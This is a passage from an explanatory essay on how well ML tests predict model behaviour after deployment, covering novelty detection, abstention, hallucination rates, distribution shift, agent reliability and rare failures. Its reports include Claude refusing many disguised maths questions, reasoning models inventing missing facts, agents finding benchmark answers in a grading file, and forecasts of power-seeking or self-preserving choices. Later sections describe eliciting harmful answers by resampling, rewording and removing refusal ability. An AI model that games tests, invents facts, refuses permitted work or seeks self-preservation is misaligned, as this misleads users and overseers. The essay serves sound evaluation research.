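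Researchers trained a network to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Classifiers are also uncertain about photographs that contain objects from several familiar classes, even though these photographs are not novel. Confidence-based scores separated such photographs from novel ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 models, these scores missed more than 60% of novel images on average when the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

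The usual remedies have their own problems:

- Training on examples of novelty improved detection on most test sets. However, it reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects in altered images, which the researchers wanted the model to handle.
- An "anything else" class helped only with novelties like the examples. Li and colleagues trained a network to separate keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then recognised bottles and cans as novel but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which resemble the original classes more.
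- Disagreement among models shrinks as they see more familiar data, because the data settle what each model should predict. It can shrink even where the models should still be unsure about novel inputs.
- Larger models learned more useful features, but slowly. Even the features of a very large model trained on internet-scale data left an error of more than 5% on one difficult set, whatever detector used them.

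This is a strong argument against a universal detector, but a weaker one against using these methods at all. A distance score could still help a bank that mainly worries about typing errors and blank fields. Some poor results come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports a benchmark whose "novel" set included a class from the training data. Correcting the error raised a detector's AUROC from 0.326, worse than chance, to 0.911. The paper presents this finding as complementary to Li and colleagues' argument, since both identify a gap between what detectors achieve and what someone with examples of the novelty could achieve.

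Sometimes a model's features contain no sign that an input is novel. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on models that predict the properties of materials. It also trained a classifier on labelled familiar and novel examples, which no real detector would have. On three of the five tasks, this classifier still had an AUROC of about 0.5, no better than chance. On the other two it reached 0.60, compared with an average of about 0.52 for the real detectors. A better detector might improve results on those two tasks, but the other three would need a model that learned different features.

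### Changes that leave the inputs alike

A detector of any design gives an input x a score s(x). Suppose the context changes but applicants keep sending in the same kinds of form. Then for every threshold λ,

P(s(x) > λ) after the change = P(s(x) > λ) before it

because the forms have the same distribution and the detector does the same calculation on them. The recession raised the default rate of certain electricians from 3% to 15% without altering what they wrote on their applications. A detector that flagged 5% of their forms during the boom would flag 5% during the recession and miss the other 95%. The collapse in used-car prices is equally invisible to it. This is the extreme case of overlap, so no better detector can help.

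The bank needs information that isn't on the forms. If somebody thought to add used-car prices and local unemployment to the model's inputs, a detector could flag values unlike any in its earlier data. The bank could also monitor defaults. Of 200 loans to these electricians, it would expect about 6 to default at the old rate and 30 at the new one, a difference too large to attribute to chance, but this evidence would come late. Even when the inputs do contain signs of a changed context, a system may give them too little weight, as AI models did in security tests in 2026 when they discounted evidence that the network around them was real.

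### Abstention in language models

A language model can abstain by saying that it doesn't know or by asking for a missing detail. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests this with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. In one example, a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram but doesn't state the dog's weight. The questions fall into six groups: unknown answers, false premises, answers that may have changed since training, answers that depend on opinion, missing background facts, and unclear intentions. The researchers made some of the mathematics questions by deleting necessary information from solvable problems.

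The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. A second language model judged the responses and agreed with human judgements 88% of the time. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on a medical set with missing details. Model size had almost no effect on average. Additional training in step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. The reasoning models often invented the missing facts, or gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning.

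These models, which include GPT-4o and o1, are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about the best current systems, but the explanation may still apply. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models could internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but failed to abstain. In such cases the model recognises the problem but doesn't act on it, which is more a matter of training than of missing knowledge. A model that earns a point for each right answer and loses nothing for a wrong one has no incentive to abstain, however poor its chances.

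A newer test, AA-Omniscience from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, penalises wrong answers to factual questions in business, law, health, science and other fields. Its net score adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for an incorrect answer and gives nothing for a refusal, so guessing raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 50%. The right cut-off depends on how much harm a mistake does. The bank lost four times as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan, so it needed a repayment probability above 80%.

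The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version, defines it as

incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the share of incorrect answers among all the questions that a model did not get right, which differs from the share of its answers that are false. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and 10 incorrectly, and declines the other 10. Its hallucination rate is 10/20, or 50%. Another answers 20 correctly and 8 incorrectly, and declines 72, for a rate of 8/80, or 10%. The second model is better at declining questions it would otherwise get wrong, but a user who gets an answer from it has a 29% chance of being misled (8 in 28), compared with 11% for the first model (10 in 90).

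The autumn 2026 results show why accuracy and the hallucination rate need to be read together. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. Those figures imply that about 12% of its responses were incorrect and that its hallucination rate was a little over half. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at a medium setting, and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rates, both 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, had the third lowest, at 8%.

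Models that know the same amount can also differ in how often they guess. In the original test, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Grok 4 and GPT-5 both answered 39% of the questions correctly, but their hallucination rates, the share of the remaining questions that they answered incorrectly, were 64% and 81%. Grok 4 therefore gave incorrect answers to about 39% of all the questions and GPT-5 to about 49%. The 2026 version removed questions that had become too easy, so its scores are not directly comparable with these.

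### Missing facts and unimagined situations

A question about the date of a court ruling specifies the kind of fact a model needs. If the model lacks the date and declines to guess, it has handled a known unknown. But sometimes nobody has asked about the fact that matters. Suppose a manager asks a language model whether a restaurant that has been profitable for ten years can repay a $30,000 loan, and neither of them mentions that the government has just closed all restaurants. The model could answer from the accounts without inventing any facts, and its answer would be badly wrong. A low hallucination rate is weak evidence that a model would first ask whether anything had changed.

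Rozumnyi and colleagues measured a similar difference with images. They used models that compare a picture with words, and scored each image by

similarity to familiar names / (similarity to familiar names + similarity to other names)

so that a picture closer to a name on the second list looks novel. Without a second list, their best model of this kind missed 72% of the novel images, again with a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar ones. With a list of about 19,600 near relatives of the familiar classes, written by a language model, it missed 51%. When the researchers supplied the correct names of the 522 novel classes, it missed only 6%.

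The model's features contained enough information to identify most of the novel images, but the detector needed someone to supply the right names. This approach is promising for known gaps, and language models can help people add more names to the list. AbstentionBench comes somewhat closer to testing real ignorance, because models must notice a missing detail without being prompted to look for it, but a person still had to know which detail to delete. It is harder to test whether a model would recognise a situation nobody has imagined, because whoever writes the question has already imagined it.

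## Whether good performance carries over to a changed context

A system that fails to detect a change in its surroundings can still perform well if what it learned remains true after the change. The bank's test score covers only applicants from the old pool, so the bank needs another way to judge how the model would do with applicants from a new pool.

### A ceiling on the error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how much worse a model can do. For a model that sorts cases into two classes,

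new error ≤ old error + ½d + λ

where d is a distance between the old inputs and the new ones. The last term, λ, is the smallest total that any single rule of the same type could achieve by adding its error in the old setting to its error in the new one.

When the bank opened its website, the self-employed went from 1% of its customers to 30%. Any two rules the model could have learned may disagree more often on one set of forms than on the other, and ½d is the largest such difference between the old forms and the new. Two rules that agree on salaried applicants but give opposite answers for all the self-employed disagree on 1% of the old forms and 30% of the new, so ½d is 29 percentage points. If the best single rule would get 4% of salaried applicants and 8% of the self-employed wrong, its error is 4.0% with the old mix and 5.2% with the new one, and λ is the sum, 9.2 points. The ceiling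 on the model's new error is therefore 4.2 + 29 + 9.2, or 42.4%, while its actual new error was 8.8%.

The proof has three steps. First, the model's error rate on new forms is at most the best rule's error rate on new forms plus the rate at which the two disagree on them. Second, that rate of disagreement is at most their rate of disagreement on old forms plus ½d. Third, the two can disagree on an old form only if one of them is wrong about it, so their rate of disagreement on old forms is at most the sum of their error rates on old forms.

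The bank can estimate the distance without knowing who repaid. It marks old forms 0 and new forms 1, and trains a classifier to tell them apart. The best one here guesses "new" for the self-employed and "old" for everyone else, so it is wrong about 1% of the old forms and 70% of the new ones, and

d = 2 × (1 − 0.01 − 0.70) = 0.58

Half of that is the same 29 points. The full theorem adds an allowance for estimating the distance from samples. With 40,000 forms from each pool and a family of rules with a VC dimension (a measure of flexibility) of only 10, the allowance is about 30 points at 95% confidence. For a large neural network, the bound on the error would usually be above 100%, so it is more useful as a list of what can go wrong than as a forecast.

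The bank can't estimate λ this way, because λ includes an error on new cases, which nobody can calculate without knowing how some of them turned out. Suppose restaurant owners apply in the week the government orders them to close, before the closure shows in their accounts. Their forms look just like the old ones, so the distance is zero. But 5% of such owners used to default and 90% now will, and nothing on the forms shows which. A rule that predicts repayment for all of them is wrong on 5% of the old cases and 90% of the new. One that always predicts default is wrong on 95% and 10%. The first rule has the lower total, so λ is 95 points and the bound allows an error of 100%. The bank can't work this out without knowing the 90% figure. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) makes the general point that a model may fail to adapt even when the distance between the inputs is zero.

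If the bank adds the closure order to the model's inputs, λ drops to 15 points, because one rule can now predict repayment when there is no order and default when there is one. But ½d rises to its maximum of 100 points, because none of the old forms came with an order. The danger is still there, now as part of ½d, which the bank can measure before anyone defaults.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

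Even if a rule that works well in both settings exists, training may not find it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score about equally well on the ordinary test. They looked for cases where such models behave differently outside that test, as the bank's two models did with the restaurant owner.

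Researchers trained the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random numbers that set its starting weights. On ordinary test photographs, accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict how well it would do on the pixelated ones compared with the other models.

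The researchers also made ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again varying only the random numbers, this time in the last stage of training. The versions' accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set. Two versions gave probabilities that matched the true rates of disease almost equally well on the four familiar camera types, but on the new type, one version's probabilities matched much better than the other's. A clinic with the new type of camera would have had trouble choosing between these two versions from test results on the familiar types.

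When a training process is underspecified, repeating it produces a model with different faults. This differs from the better-known problem of a misleading clue, where repeating the training would produce the same fault. For example, one skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious spots. The ink predicted cancer in the training photographs, so any model that scored well would tend to use it.

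D'Amour and colleagues repeated the ImageNet experiment with 30 versions of a larger model first trained on about 300 million images. Average accuracy on pixelated photographs rose to 55.5%, and the standard deviation across versions fell to 0.8 points. On photographs with altered contrast, average accuracy rose from 9.1% to 46.2%, but the standard deviation also rose, from 0.8 to 1.9 points. Broader training made the models much better on average, but some of their behaviour still depended on chance.

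### A straight line and its exceptions

Around the same time, researchers were collecting examples of real distribution shifts. The WILDS benchmark includes satellite images from later years than the training images, wildlife photographs from cameras in new places, and tissue slides from a hospital not included in the training data. Developers could use it to measure how much accuracy a model lost under these changes.

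In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues used some of these data to study more than 3,000 trained models. They plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data, and the points often fell almost exactly on a straight line. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on new images collected in much the same way, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation. For 162 satellite-image models, it accounted for 98.4%.

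The axes of these plots convert each accuracy into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. If a shift lowers every model's position by half a unit, a model with 84% accuracy drops to 69% and one with 97.7% drops to 93.3%, so the more accurate model loses less. Changing a model's size, training it for longer or giving it more data of the same kind moved it along the line but not above it.

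This result is compatible with the ImageNet experiment, in which ordinary scores predicted almost nothing about performance on pixelated images. Miller and colleagues compared models whose accuracy ranged from poor to excellent, whereas D'Amour and colleagues compared models within a fraction of a point of one another. A buyer can therefore learn a lot from test scores when choosing between a weak model and a strong one, but has to test two equally strong models in the new conditions.

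The line also disappeared for some shifts. On tissue slides, which hospitals stain and photograph differently, models that were 95% accurate at familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95% at the new one. Averaging each model's results over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Artificially varying the training images narrowed it but did not remove it either. Even among artificial changes to CIFAR-10 images, accuracy followed a line for fog but not for one common type of random noise.

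OpenAI's image model CLIP, released in 2021 and trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web, lay well above the usual line. It kept much more of its accuracy on several altered versions of ImageNet than earlier models with similar scores. In 2022, a team including Ludwig Schmidt, one of Miller's co-authors, varied the factors that might explain this one at a time, such as the captions, the training method and the images. They found that the diversity of the training images accounted for nearly all of the advantage. This is probably the clearest experimental evidence that broad training helps, though it covers only shifts between collections of photographs.

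### Reworded and disguised problems

Language models have overcome some well-known failures of this kind. In a 2024 study, adding one irrelevant clause to school mathematics problems cut some models' accuracy by up to 65%. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reused the 100 problems behind that result and altered them in seven ways at increasing strengths. GPT-4o mini's accuracy collapsed when irrelevant context was added, but the accuracy of the newer o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash did not. The two studies used different prompts, so their effect sizes aren't comparable.

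The leading models show a similar improvement on harder problems. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) disguised questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, with 13 mechanical changes to the text. The leading models mostly kept their accuracy, except that Claude refused to answer many of the disguised questions. Models with downloadable weights lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average, and up to 100% under some of the changes.

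Even so, models with nearly equal scores can perform differently when the problems change. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tested how well models could work out what short programs do. GPT-5.2 scored 99.12% and Gemini 3 Pro 99.10%. After the researchers altered the problems, GPT-5.2 lost about a fifth of its accuracy and Gemini 3 Pro lost none. Unlike the random-seed experiment, this comparison involved models from different companies, but a customer could not have predicted the difference from the original scores.

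Small changes also still lower the accuracy of later models. According to *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), keyboard typos lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.4 Thinking by an average of 14.7 percentage points, the largest drop among the leading models tested. The samples were small, so the exact ranking may not hold. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) tested 13 kinds of disturbance in long scientific conversations with eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Average accuracy fell from 88.7% to 83.2%. This loss is modest compared with the collapses of 2024, but the error rate rose by almost half, from 11.3% to 16.8%.

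### Problems that came after training

A model may do well on an altered problem because it remembers the original, so researchers also test models on problems that did not exist when training ended. *Towards Comprehensive Benchmarking Infrastructure for LLMs In Software Engineering* (2026) reports that scores on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems labeled by release date, fall by 15–20% on problems released after a model's training data ends. It attributes the drop to models having seen the earlier problems.

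Later contests are also harder, which could explain a drop in accuracy after a model's cut-off date. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) separates the effects of difficulty and memory by comparing each model with controls whose training data ended after the last problem. Suppose a model's accuracy drops by 20 points at its cut-off date and the controls' accuracy drops by 12 points at the same date. That date has no special significance for the controls, so 12 points reflect harder problems, and only the other 8 suggest memory.

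Studies that take account of difficulty have had mixed results. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) asked AI agents to rediscover published scientific findings. On easy tasks, an agent running GPT-5 scored 61.8 for findings from before its cut-off and 61.6 for later ones. It did somewhat worse on later findings of medium difficulty and somewhat better on later hard ones, but the margins of error were wide throughout. Memory may matter more for repairing software. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on crashes in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The model's repairs matched the programmers' actual fixes more often for bugs from before the cut-off.

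Scores on older software benchmarks have become poor evidence of how a model would handle an unfamiliar program. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that all the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce the official solution or exact problem details for some tasks. In a sample of tasks that models often failed, at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct answers. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor but withdrew that advice in July, when, according to *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), an audit estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken. A model can therefore score too high because it remembers the answers or too low because the grading is wrong.

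### Running the same task again

AI agents use tools to carry out tasks, such as approving refunds for a bank, as well as answering questions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tests used two benchmarks: 165 questions from GAIA that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning, and 26 of the 50 tasks in τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service. The study excluded the other 24 τ-bench tasks because they contained errors.

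They ran each task five times under the same conditions, and also with five paraphrases of the instructions. In other runs they made tools fail with a probability of 20%, or changed the format of the data, for example from "14:00" to "2:00 PM". Each agent rated its confidence after finishing. Twelve measures summarise the results, and Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the scores, on which 1 is perfect. These are seven of them:

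| Measure | What it compares | Range across the 15 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Results of repeated runs of one task | 0.55–0.87 |
| Fault robustness | Accuracy with and without tool failures | 0.81–1.00 |
| Format robustness | Accuracy with changed and original data formats | 0.82–1.00 |
| Prompt robustness | Accuracy with paraphrased and original instructions | 0.76–0.96 |
| Calibration | Average confidence and actual success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
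| Discrimination | Confidence on successful and failed tasks (0.5 is chance) | 0.54–0.75 |
| Compliance | Tasks without a broken rule, as a share of all tasks | 0.67–0.99 |

Outcome consistency for a task with success rate p is

(2p − 1)²

An agent scores 1 if it succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five, 0.36 if it succeeds in four, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. The measure is designed not to reward accuracy, so the weakest agent, with an accuracy of 16.7%, could score 0.80. A prompt robustness of 0.84 means that an agent that solves 75 of 100 tasks as originally worded would solve 63 when someone rephrases them.

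Most agents recovered well from failed tools and changed formats. Rewording the tasks caused more trouble, especially on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of a question can lead to a different search. Calibration improved a lot in recent models, but discrimination did not improve reliably. The most accurate agent solved 80.0% of tasks but tied for the lowest discrimination score, 0.54, so its confidence was almost useless for choosing which answers to check.

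The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety is kept separate so that a good average cannot hide a rare disaster. The score ranged from 0.69 to 0.87, while accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80.0%. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress in capability brought only small gains in reliability. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced.

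The overall gain looks larger when measured as the shortfall from a perfect score, which fell by more than half, from 0.31 for the least reliable agent to 0.13 for the most reliable. In *New Paper*, an essay about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that a straight-line projection would take agents to perfect reliability in three years. They doubt this projection because they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before. They also discuss the objection that unpredictable errors stop mattering once errors are rare enough. For agents that act alone where mistakes have serious consequences, they think this would require an accuracy between 99.9% and 99.999%.

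The study is limited because it uses one set of supporting software for each benchmark and relies on a language model to judge whether agents broke the rules. Before the final version, the researchers discovered that agents could find GAIA's answers in a file meant for grading or on public websites. They blocked these routes and corrected the consistency formula, which had given a score of zero to any task without a unanimous result. Developers have since released stronger models, which may be more reliable.

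### What broad training can and cannot carry over

These experiments are solid evidence for broad training. In terms of the bound, a broader training set reduces the distance between the training inputs and later ones. The gains are uneven, however, and a buyer can't tell from an ordinary test score which models benefited.

A more serious limitation is that nearly all the tests of altered problems use changes that leave the right answer the same, such as a typo, a paraphrase or a new date format. The model only has to keep doing what it did before. By choosing such changes, the researchers have in effect made λ small. A model could score perfectly on all these tests and still approve a loan to an owner whose restaurant the government has just closed.

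A benchmark of known shifts cannot establish how a model will handle shifts that nobody has imagined. A model's average performance on the benchmark would predict its performance on a new shift only if that shift came from the same pool as the tested ones, and there is no reason to assume it would. Even results on known shifts do not predict one another well. For example, accuracy followed the line closely in fog but not under random noise.

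There are also failures that no sensible person would think to list. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) reports that when researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13, it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. It rejected most small sums in the same way, although it could plainly add the numbers correctly. Tests with harder arithmetic would not have revealed this fault, because it appeared when someone asked the model to check a correct sum.

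Tests can use events that happened after the model was trained, so researchers don't have to imagine the new cases. For example, new bugs appear in the Linux kernel whether or not a researcher has thought of them. But most new bugs resemble old ones, so a model that repairs a year's worth of them has shown only that it can handle the kinds of bugs that were typical that year.

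## Whether ordinary tests can forecast rare failures

A year without failures is evidence about the next year if conditions stay the same. How strong that evidence is depends mainly on the number of trials.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails independently with probability p on each trial. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually reject any value of p that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value they cannot reject satisfies

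(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a bank's model handles 300 applications without a serious error, the bank can be 95% confident that the rate of serious errors is below 3/300, or 1%. It can't conclude much more than that, because a model that makes a serious error once in 1,000 applications on average would still have a 74% chance of handling 300 without one.

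Kalra and Paddock (2016) did this calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. A driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no deadlier, roughly the distance Waymo's cars had covered by June 2026. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years to drive that far. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

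The car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components. That standard would reduce the required test distance to about 64 million miles, but cars exactly as deadly as human drivers would pass the test half the time.

Measuring a death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the rate to within 20% would require observing about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the test fleet. Safer cars would need even more miles, because deaths would be rarer.

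In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) complains that the paper mentions neither of two aerospace papers that made the argument almost 25 years earlier. Another engineer on the list calls the paper dated, because researchers have since explored the limits of such calculations. One limit is that every trial must test the same system in the same conditions. A fleet whose software is updated every month never accumulates 275 million miles with one version, and miles driven with older versions are only partial evidence about the newest one.

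### Small tests and large deployments

Language models don't need years to accumulate trials, but developers release them to so many users that even very rare failures will occur. Consider a failure that happens once in 100,000 queries. A test with 1,000 queries misses it with probability

(1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

A failure that occurs in 1 of every 100,000 queries will happen about 100 times if users send 10 million queries. If a developer's test found no failures but was only large enough to show that the failure rate was probably below 0.3%, that result would allow up to 30,000 failures in the same 10 million queries.

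Asking each test question only once can miss failures, because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random and can answer the same question differently each time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 313 harmful requests on five small models trained to refuse such requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it chose words partly at random and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five models, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

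### The chance of something new

The rule of three covers failures that testers would recognise. The Good–Turing estimate gives the chance that the next situation will be of a kind that has never occurred before. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed it while working on German codes during the Second World War. If N is the number of recorded situations and N₁ is the number that are the only one of their kind, then

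P(next is of a new kind) ≈ N₁/N

If 120 of 10,000 recorded situations are each the only one of their kind, the estimated chance that the next situation will be of a new kind is 120/10,000, or 1.2%. The reason is that if one record is removed at random, there is a 1.2% chance that the other 9,999 include none of its kind, and the next situation should be new about as often.

This estimate comes close to measuring unknown unknowns, since it gives a probability for situations that nobody has listed. But it depends on how people sort the records. If the bank treats every income as a separate kind of application, nearly every form is unique and the estimate approaches 100%. The estimate is zero if the bank recognises only salaried and self-employed applicants.

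The estimate also assumes that the next situation comes from the same distribution as the others. Even if the bank correctly calculated 1.2% from ten years of economic growth, the figure might no longer hold if the government closed every restaurant the next morning. Nor does the estimate measure harm. It treats a new kind of application the same way whether it is a single request from a beekeeper or the first of thousands from ruined restaurant owners.

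### Forecasting from the worst queries

A test with no failures can still provide evidence of how close the system came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses this evidence to forecast failures in deployments much larger than the test. It defines a query's elicitation probability as the probability that a model's answer shows a particular behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a poison. If the model refuses a query 9,999 times in 10,000 and gives the instructions once, the elicitation probability is 0.01%, although a single trial would probably make the query look safe.

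Many queries with low elicitation probabilities can add up to a large risk. If n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance that at least one of them produces the behaviour is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If a million queries each have an independent 1 in 200,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 99.3%. However, much of the risk often comes from the few worst queries, and a deployment larger than the test will usually include worse ones than the test did.

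To forecast how much worse, Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tails of very different distributions approach one of only three shapes. The researchers give each query a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with its elicitation probability p, and assume that the scores have the shape called a Gumbel distribution. Far enough into the tail, the share S of queries that score above ψ then follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

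ln S(ψ) = b − aψ

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n and converting the score back to a probability gives

−ln Q(n) = K n^(−1/a)

where K is a constant. This is a power law, so each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks −ln Q(n) by the same proportion.

If the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁶, the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. Shrinking it by another quarter gives 10⁻⁴·⁵, or about 1 in 32,000, for the worst query in 10,000. The worst in 100,000 would have a probability of about 1 in 2,400. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test, so their forecasts depend less on single queries than this example does.

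Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. In most of the experiments, they used the tested model's probabilities for each word to calculate how likely it was to write one particular harmful sentence, so they did not need to sample repeatedly. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

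The new method's forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 50 on average, while those of a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores were wrong by a factor of about 250. The new method was within a factor of ten 72% of the time, which suggests that a minority of its forecasts missed by much more. It underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Forecasts from 1,000 queries were wrong by a factor of about 20 on average for the chance of at least one harmful answer in deployments of up to 500,000 queries.

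In a smaller but more realistic experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 or 500 answers to each query and looked for a key word instead of one fixed sentence. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would produce the word in more than half of its answers.

The researchers also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions in multiple-choice questions, using 100,000 different sets of instructions for jobs such as sales or medicine. When none of the tested instructions made the model favour such an action, their forecasts of its highest probability in the larger set were wrong by an average of 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for forecasts based on a bell curve.

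An error of a factor of 50 would be unacceptable in an insurance premium, but these forecasts can still warn a developer that a behaviour absent from a test will probably appear after release. The forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many queries as the tests, while popular models receive billions. Jones and colleagues think longer forecasts would work because the line would need to extend only a little further, but they have not checked this. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same distribution, an assumption that would fail if users changed their queries in response to the model's refusals.

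### Making the failure common

Angell and colleagues reduce the cost of measuring a rare failure by first creating a version of the model that fails often. They calculate the average difference between the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless examples, and add a multiple of this difference while the altered model writes. The altered model complies with harmful requests more often. To recover the original model's failure rate, the researchers use importance sampling, which gives each harmful answer a weight of

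(probability that the original writes it) / (probability that the altered model writes it)

Researchers add up the weights of the harmful answers and divide by the total number of answers, including the harmless ones. If the altered model gives a harmful answer 10% of the time and the original gives it 0.01% of the time, that answer's weight is 1/1,000. In 500 answers, the altered model would give it about 50 times, and the estimated failure rate for the original model would be 50 × (1/1,000) / 500 = 0.01%. Sampling 500 answers from the original model would most likely produce no failures.

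The altered model mustn't be too different from the original. If it mostly writes harmful answers that the original would hardly ever give, most of the weights are tiny, and a few large ones can dominate the estimate. The researchers therefore mixed the two models in various proportions and used a tenth of the requests to select the settings with the smallest expected error.

Importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match estimates from 10,000 ordinary answers. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 10,000 ordinary answers would contain only about one failure, so they are a weak check on estimates of lower probabilities.

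A method from May 2026 needs even fewer samples. It mixes the original model's word scores with those of a version whose ability to refuse has been removed, and measures how often each mixture complies with a request. Below a compliance rate of 50%, the logarithm of the rate falls roughly linearly as the original model's share of the mixture increases. Suppose the mixture complies 40% of the time when that share is 0.6, and 4% when it is 0.7. Extending the line to a share of 1, which is the original model alone, gives a rate of 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000. Sampling 100 answers at each of the first two settings would have been enough to see some failures.

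This method was tested on a small model, Qwen 3 4B, with harmful requests that the model had refused 100 times in a row. The task was to distinguish the requests the model would accept at least once in 100,000 tries from the rest. The method matched ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers, and did better than importance sampling. However, performance was measured by AUROC, which depends only on how well a method ranks the requests, so a method can score well even if every probability it estimates is ten times too high. The straight line is also only an observed pattern and may not hold for other models or behaviours.

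Both methods require access to the model's internal workings or word scores, and a judge that recognises harmful answers. They also work best if the altered model fails in the same ways as the original. For example, a bank's chatbot might occasionally advise customers to hide a debt, and more often advise them to invent an employer. If removing its safety training makes only the advice about debts more common, a modest number of samples may include no advice to invent an employer, so the estimate will miss the more frequent failure.

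Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes in wording can greatly change the failure rate. They had another model reword each of 309 requests 25 times, without trying to trick the models under test. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was about 1 in 8 million, but it rose to 28% for the worst of the 25 rewordings. A precise estimate for one query can therefore be far off for another with the same meaning.

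Even estimates for many queries can describe only the pool those queries came from. Measurements from a random 30% of the rewordings gave good forecasts of the worst cases in the other 70%. But a random split makes the two groups alike, so this result has the same limitation as the bank's test on held-back loans.

### Estimating risk without a failing input

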